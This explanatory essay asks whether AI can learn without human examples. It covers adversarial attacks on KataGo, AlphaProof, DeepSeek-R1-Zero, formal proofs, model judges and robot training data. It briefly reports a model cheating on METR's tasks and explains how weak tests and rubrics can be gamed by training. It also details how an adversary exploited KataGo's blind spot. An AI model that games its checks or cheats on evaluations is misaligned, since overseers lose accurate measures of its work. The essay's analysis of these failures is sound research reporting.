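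### Harmless mistakes and human conventions

A program that starts from random play loses an enormous number of games, but in a simulator those losses only use up computing time. Pluribus could play trillions of hands before it faced a professional, whereas a beginner who learned that way at a casino would run out of money. All the programs discussed here practised where mistakes were harmless, so their results can't show whether human examples become necessary when mistakes do harm.

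There is much more evidence about conventions. DORA learned Diplomacy without human games and played badly with people, while Diplodocus combined self-play with human data and played well with them. Bridge raises a similar problem because partners use bids to tell each other about their cards, and what a bid means depends on their agreements. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that a program beat bridge world champions in 2022, but only in a simplified version without bidding.

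### Which conditions were necessary?

| Condition | Where it was missing | Were human examples needed there? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cheap games | No clear case | Untested | Probably necessary |
| Exact simulator for looking ahead | Atari, Minecraft | No | Helpful; a learned model can replace it |
| Automatic check | Predicting human chess moves, writing Diplomacy messages | Yes | Necessary |
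| Equal opponent | Minecraft, training against KataGo | No | Replaceable by human design |
| Informative random play | Generals.io, StarCraft II | No in Generals.io; AlphaStar's method needed them | Replaceable by human design, at least in simpler games |
| Perfect information | Poker, Stratego | No | Helpful |
| Harmless mistakes | No clear case | Untested | Probably necessary when learning from random play |
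| No reliance on human conventions | Diplomacy with people | Yes, so far | Necessary unless the program can learn the conventions during play |

These conclusions come from comparing games that also differ in other ways. Nobody has removed the conditions one by one from a single game.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go meets every condition in the table, yet self-play left the strongest Go programs with a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues trained a program against KataGo, and their program won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points over KataGo, but the program lost to human amateurs.

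The adversary had learned to exploit one mistake. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. A person can easily see the threat and respond to it.

Wang and colleagues used a method much like AlphaZero's, except that their program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training.

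More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

People can use the strategy too. A Go expert on the team studied the games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his online games against a highly ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Other players have exploited the same weakness in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs.

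KataGo remains far ahead of people in more ordinary games. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought he would do well to win even one game. Shin said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap.

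### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with these rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training, the attacking program won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional layers combine information from small areas of the board. The table shows how well new attacks did against each repaired program. The figures for December 2023 also appear in *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plainer account of the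 work.

| Repair | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

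The repairs made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more, but none removed the weakness. All the attacks in the table still relied on rings. Another attack used a different method and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, though it did less well against deeper search.

The nine-round defender was good at stopping attacks it had practised against, but it still failed against slightly different rings. The differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works. The defender seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

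### Positions that self-play never visits

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because the program practises only against an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as it does. If its network wrongly treats a ring as safe, neither side attacks or defends the ring, and the game ends without exposing the mistake. Random noise in the search may produce one unusual move, but capturing a large ring takes a long series of them.

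An exact equilibrium strategy would have no such weakness. Self-play only approximates one, and the approximation can be poor in positions the program rarely reaches. Ratings from ordinary games won't reveal this problem. People had used KataGo for years as a training partner and analysis tool, apparently without anyone exploiting the rings, until Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses. Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos were therefore a good test of its strength but provide limited evidence about whether it has similar weaknesses.

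Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or using methods such as DeepNash's that aim more directly at an equilibrium. They did not test whether either would work in Go.

Adding ordinary human games is unlikely to be enough. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other combined convolutional and transformer layers. Using 24 games from the original attack, they estimated that it would succeed 70% of the time against the first network and 24% against the second. The combined design helped considerably, but training on human games had not protected the convolutional network, perhaps because strong players rarely let such rings become a danger.

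## Does the precedent hold in mathematics and programming?

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests, so mathematics and programming are natural places to try AlphaZero's method. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in both. But the leading systems were all first trained on human text, and their checks are less reliable than the rules of Go.

### The argument that the method is general

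Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed the alternatives. Researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, which makes human knowledge look like one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it outperform the rest.

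Chess engines fit this pattern, since Stockfish's developers eventually deleted the rules that experts had helped to write. Language models fit it less clearly, because they learn to predict text that people wrote and so use enormous amounts of both computation and human data. Sutton explains why the computation matters but does not show that a program can do without the data.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued that developers were running out of high-quality human data and that imitation alone could not take programs far beyond what people already know. They predicted that future programs would learn mostly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions. One of their main examples was AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems.

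### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the program treats a proof as a game for one player. A position consists of what the proof has established and what remains to be shown. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero's explores sequences of tactics.

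Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so short proofs do best. If a tactic splits the problem into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the position is worth −7 instead of −10, because only the longer part counts. This encourages the program to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof used human work at every stage of its training:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematical text.
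2. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
3. In the reinforcement learning stage, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements. A language model had produced these by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions. Steps from Mathlib still made up 10% of the training data.

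AlphaProof needed the problems because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty Go board, from which self-play can reach every other position. The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem was still a valid statement that the program could try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof also had no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. Instead, the training system favoured new problems and those that the program had recently solved in only some attempts. It gave lower priority to problems that the program always or never solved.

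Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. The program solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. The gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

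The programs had advantages over the students. Experts translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days of extra training on variations of the problem. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning steadily improved AlphaProof's results on problems outside its training set, beyond the level it had reached by imitating human proofs. But it remained much weaker in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. After this training, it solved 20% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory. The translation program was also weakest in combinatorics, where it translated 33% of a sample of problems correctly, compared with 77% in number theory. Poorer practice problems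 may therefore have held AlphaProof back, although combinatorics could also be harder to express and prove in Lean.

The first AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, came closer to AlphaGo Zero's approach. Its network learned from about 100 million artificial examples, made by a program that drew random geometric figures and deduced facts about them. It solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems without learning from human proofs. School geometry has a small vocabulary and a limited set of deduction rules, which people supplied, so this success does not show that the approach would work in the rest of mathematics.

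### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

AlphaProof can only work in Lean. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a program that reasons in ordinary language and learned to solve problems without seeing any worked solutions. A simple procedure rewarded it for reaching a correct final answer or writing code that ran correctly, and for keeping to a set format. The program could reason in any way that led to the right answer.

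For each problem, the training procedure collects a group of answers and compares them:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are correct. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

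The model therefore had to solve some problems before this training began. It could do so because DeepSeek built R1-Zero on V3, a large language model already trained on human text. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The score reached 86.7% when R1-Zero answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted. A network with random weights would have written gibberish and scored nothing. Human text gave R1-Zero a starting point for exploration, as replays did for AlphaStar.

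People may have supplied the problems too, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes their sources as unknown.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning to start training its main model, R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A later stage added about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Many were R1's best answers, and others came from tasks that did not involve reasoning.

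DeepSeek restored the examples mainly to make the model easier to use. A reward for correct answers does not favour reasoning that people can follow, just as self-play in Hanabi does not favour hints that people understand.

### Models that set their own problems

Self-play also supplies new practice positions in Go, whereas AlphaProof depended on problems that people had written. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence in *Absolute Zero*. In their system, one language model both writes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, for example, the model might have to find an input that gives 7. A computer runs the program to check the answer.

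The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for setting useful ones. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting that puzzle is:

1 − s, or 0 if it always or never succeeds

The setter receives a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the model solves once in four attempts, and no reward for one that is impossible or too easy.

Zhao and colleagues' model scored higher on average on programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, "zero" refers only to the data in this last stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

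Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. One model learned both to insert bugs into existing programs and to fix them, with tests to check the fixes. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Throughout training, it also did better than a version that learned from human descriptions of bugs. The method still relied on programs written by people.

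### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a language model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. One test is to let the model try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a problem has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it has not learned to solve a problem that was previously out of reach.

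Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mostly taught the models to choose lines of reasoning they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of what they tried.

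Some of those successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. But luck is a poor explanation for the similar results on programming problems, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

The training runs may also have been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it was given.

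The test reveals little, because a Go program that plays random legal moves could also beat a champion if it had enough attempts. Through training, AlphaGo Zero became likely to play excellent moves that it had once played extremely rarely, and few people would deny that it gained an ability. The results of Yue and colleagues still matter for the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, because they suggest that much of the improvement from short training runs depends on what the model had learned from human text.

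### Research mathematics in 2026

Language models began attempting research problems in mathematics before anyone had a quick way to check most of their work. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, they found that publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI thought that an internal model had probably solved six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness in such problems is "hard to establish without expert review".

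Later in the year, OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints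 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An automatic check can confirm that a result is true, but not that it is worth knowing.

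In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib said they had "full confidence" in it, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Some additional checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the completed ones had found no errors.

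The proof had no conventional written explanation when Business Standard published *Riemann puzzle*. Alpöge said that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

These results strongly support the claim that programs can go beyond the human work they learned from, but they are only weak evidence that programs could succeed without that work. Alpöge said he had guided Claude towards the right approach. Scientific American found that the key step in another result, from OpenAI's model Astra, combined ideas from two papers that mathematicians published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI has not released the model behind its October manuscripts, so outside researchers can't repeat the work or test how much it depended on human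 mathematics.

### What can go wrong with a formal proof?

The rules of Go determine the winner, and winning is the whole aim. The proof checker Lean is almost as exact, but it only confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses what they intended.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, this was relatively easy. Experts had already checked the statement in Mathlib, and volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

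In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. The Lean proof therefore did not verify the paper's argument, though Hansen thought it did contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

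In October, OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It presented this as part of another Clay Institute prize problem. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which the official problem description accepts only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The official wording, which the post quotes, supports the objection. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but mathematicians have to judge whether it answers the prize question.

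### Software tests that people write

Software tests are less reliable than Go's rules or Lean, because they usually check a program on a few examples. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and its tests use the lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 9). A function that always returns the last number passes both tests, so reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a correct solution.

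Tests can also reject correct programs, for instance by requiring a name the task never mentioned. Training would then discourage a good solution.

OpenAI found many faults of this second kind in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Wei and colleagues had measured their model. Its audit of 138 of the 500 problems, reported in February 2026, found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but it would be about 16% even if every other problem was sound. In another audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken.

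Measurements of ability have the same weakness. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust.

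## Does the precedent hold in work that no program can score?

Most jobs have nothing like the rules of Go, or even the proof checkers and tests used in mathematics and programming. A short delivery route may be useless because there is nowhere to park, and a client may discover a fault in a contract only when a dispute breaks out years later. The table compares four jobs against the conditions that mattered in games.

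| Job | What a computer can simulate | What counts as success | Who decides | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing deliveries | Distances and typical traffic | Cheap, punctual and safe deliveries | The company, its drivers and customers | Usually a little time, occasionally an accident |
| Handling objects with a robot | Movement, but touch less accurately | A finished task and no damage | The robot's user | Broken goods or an injury |
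| Drafting a contract | Negotiations between language models | Terms that protect the client in a dispute | The client, the other party and sometimes a court | Possibly large losses, years later |
| Teaching a child | Rough imitations of pupils | Knowledge, confidence and interest | The child, parents, school and state | Time the child can't get back |

### Routing deliveries

Routing is the most like a game. A computer can measure thousands of routes in a second, so a program could improve without human examples if the shortest route were always the best.

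Experienced drivers often leave the planned route. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a competition to predict the routes these drivers would take. The organisers supplied the drivers' past routes as examples, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). They scored each program on how closely it matched the drivers' order of stops on 3,072 hidden routes, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). Drivers look for good parking and avoid narrow streets, knowledge that *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) calls hard to build into planning software. But *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition ignored a route's total cost, one of the industry's main concerns.

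Suppose one route is 60 kilometres long and ends with 20 minutes of looking for parking, while another is 66 kilometres long and ends with 5. At 30 kilometres an hour, the extra distance takes 12 minutes, so the longer route is 3 minutes faster overall. A program given only distances will choose the slower route. Copying drivers would correct this, but so would adding parking times to the simulation, and the program could then find routes that no driver had tried.

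Examples from drivers are therefore probably replaceable. People would still have to design the task, for instance by deciding how much extra fuel an on-time delivery is worth.

### Handling objects with a robot

Handling objects is harder to simulate, because a small error in an object's simulated friction or softness can determine whether it slips. Developers of general-purpose robot models still rely heavily on human demonstrations. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes large collections of robot demonstrations as the typical training data. People often produce these demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely. A worker doing this can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

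Language models could learn from text that people had already written, tens of trillions of tokens of it by the count of Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*. Robot developers have to record most of their examples:

- LingBot-VLA learned from about 20,000 hours of real-world robot data, plus 130 recorded attempts at each test task, according to *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026).
- GEN-1, from the company Generalist, learned from more than 500,000 hours of human activity, recorded with wearable devices. One person would need about 250 years of full-time work to produce that much.
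- nanoAstra learned from over 5,000 hours of robot experience, according to *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026).
- NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of recorded human movement in November 2026, out of a million that it had collected, as O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports. Such recordings don't capture touch or the forces in a robot's joints.

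*GEN-1*, Generalist's own account from April 2026, gives some idea of what the human recordings contribute. On three tasks, including folding boxes, a network trained without them succeeded 19% of the time on average, while the same kind of network first trained on them succeeded 64% of the time. The GEN-1 model reached 99%, but it also had better algorithms and practised by reinforcement learning. Every version received robot data for each task, about an hour for GEN-1, so the test does not show what a robot could learn with no examples.

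Practice can make a robot better than the human examples it learned from, as self-play did for the first AlphaGo. GEN-1, from the robotics company Generalist, folds a box in 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and Generalist says it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, combines practice with corrections from experts, because a robot that only copied its own attempts would repeat its mistakes. Physical Intelligence's researchers argued in an interview, summarised by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that this practice has to include real robots.

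Even if a robot gets enough practice, somebody has to decide whether it has folded a shirt well enough. Generalist calls success in robotics "ultimately user-defined" and says it includes what the robot should not do. Human examples remain important for now. Even if they become unnecessary, robotics will still need users' standards and tests on real objects.

### How experts grade professional work

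Contracts are harder to score than folded shirts. Some of the best evidence on grading work of this kind comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, which include legal work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional, and each comparison took over an hour. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, though newer models have come out since.

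The team also trained a model to grade the work. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Two graders who tossed coins would agree about half the time, so the gap of about five points is larger than it sounds. The automated grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's own strongest models, and the team excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not handle properly.

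Without a reliable automatic check, a person has to review the result, which uses up much of the time the model saves. If the expert redoes any work that falls short, the average time per task is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review its work. The model won on 39% of tasks. If the expert redoes the rest alone, at 404 minutes each, the average is about 360 minutes per task. That is only 11% less than the expert working alone, although the model was 90 times faster than the expert. Even if the model always won, each task would take 113 minutes including review.

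GDPval's instructions were also unusually clear. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Lawyers often have to find out what a client wants before writing anything, so people would probably still do this part of task design even if models drafted every clause.

### Can a scoring guide replace the rules?

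Researchers try to supply the missing check with *rubrics*, written lists of criteria. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether each criterion is met. A typical reward is:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the work meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a contract should state the price (weight 1), limit the client's liability (weight 3) and let the client leave the agreement (weight 2). A draft that does only the first two scores 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary automatic check is the special case with a single criterion.

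A rubric can miss whatever its writer did not anticipate. If a contract limits liability but a later clause cancels the limit, a judge that checks only for the limit will still award the points, and training will reinforce this way of earning them.

A model judge can also score less important qualities more accurately than important ones. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared a model judge's scores with a patent attorney's. The overall correlation was 0.717 out of a maximum of 1, but it was only 0.103 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. Training a model against this judge could therefore improve a patent's drawings without improving its legal protection.

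A model used as a judge in training has to grade work by models, and it may be weakest at that. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether a model could replace a human grader of answers in German law. Measured against one expert's grades, the model passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour their own writing, and that a judge can be very consistent while agreeing poorly with people.

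Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners of Thai bar-exam essays split two to one on 3 of 15 gradings. Of 26 model judges, 22 agreed with the majority. A panel of models would have looked almost unanimous on a standard that the profession had not settled.

### Research without an answer key

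In research, doing the technical work is different from knowing whether it is any good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, much like the researchers' own, then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In both cases, the agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent.

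The agents also had AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could provide a reward for training, if they can tell good research from bad. The experiment can't establish this ability, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

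The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models may do better.

### Teaching a child

A program could practise on simulated pupils, much as the Overcooked program practised with an imitation of a human cook. Using records of children's answers, the simulation might learn to predict which mistakes follow a confusing explanation of fractions. It would be much less reliable at predicting whether a child will still like mathematics in two years.

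A test can measure how well a child has learned fractions, but a program rewarded only for test results might drill her until she hates the subject. Parents and schools disagree about how much good marks matter compared with confidence or curiosity. A program also can't learn from millions of failed lessons with real children the way AlphaGo Zero learned from lost games.

GDPval provides little evidence here because it leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people. Even so, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that models appeared to do worse in many occupations that involve building relationships or inferring what people leave unsaid.

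An AI learning to teach may no longer need recorded lessons as examples. It would still need standards for judging its teaching, and a human teacher's presence would probably still matter, since a child may make an effort because a teacher she trusts is watching. None of the experiments described here tests this judgement about children.

### How far could model judges go?

One reason for optimism is that a judge does not have to be perfect. The first AlphaGo's self-play training penalised many good moves, but these errors averaged out. If a judge picks the better of two contracts 66% of the time, the majority of 25 independent judgements will be correct about 95% of the time.

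Human experts are inconsistent too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, while the experts agreed with each other on only 58%, though the test covered just ten pairs. Checking work also takes less effort than doing it, and better models should make better judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubric rewards are already used for open-ended questions. It also describes work in which combining them with automatic checks beat using either alone. If this continues, models could be trained to do most work once people write down what they want.

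The sceptical case is that averaging removes only random errors. Training tends to find whatever the judge consistently overrates, just as an attacking program found that KataGo misjudged rings of stones. In Go, the final score revealed the mistake, but flaws in a contract may never be tested in court. Computation alone also can't determine facts about people, such as how much risk a client will accept or which side of the road people drive on.

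Physical testing is also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot that folds a box in 12 seconds would need almost two years to make as many attempts, although 700 robots could make them in a day. Adding equipment can't shorten a test that has to run for a school year.

Each argument is right about different jobs. Real-world testing is mainly an expense in robotics but a lasting limit in teaching. Human preferences will probably remain necessary in every job, but learning them may take far less data than imitating people does. For example, a client can explain in a few sentences what a contract must achieve without knowing how to write one.

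### Examples and workers

Whether programs can learn without human examples is a separate question from whether employers need human workers. Top Go players could still earn a very good living after programs could learn without their games.

Examples can also be in demand while the people who supply them are poorly paid. China opened 70 robot-training centres in 2026 and plans 40 more for 2027, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Antrenori de roboți”*. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* describes a Beijing studio that set a daily target of 160 recorded movements and paid 120 yuan (about $17) for a day shift. Many workers left within weeks. Millions of people can fold clothes, and a company that pays for a recording once can use it to train any number of robots.

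Fewer people can likewise be needed even where human judgement remains essential. At GDPval's averages, an expert could review almost four tasks in the time it takes to do one. If models' work became good enough to need only a review, clients would have to want almost four times as much work to keep the same number of experts busy. By contrast, delivery companies would still need people to carry parcels even if their routing programs no longer needed drivers' routes as examples.
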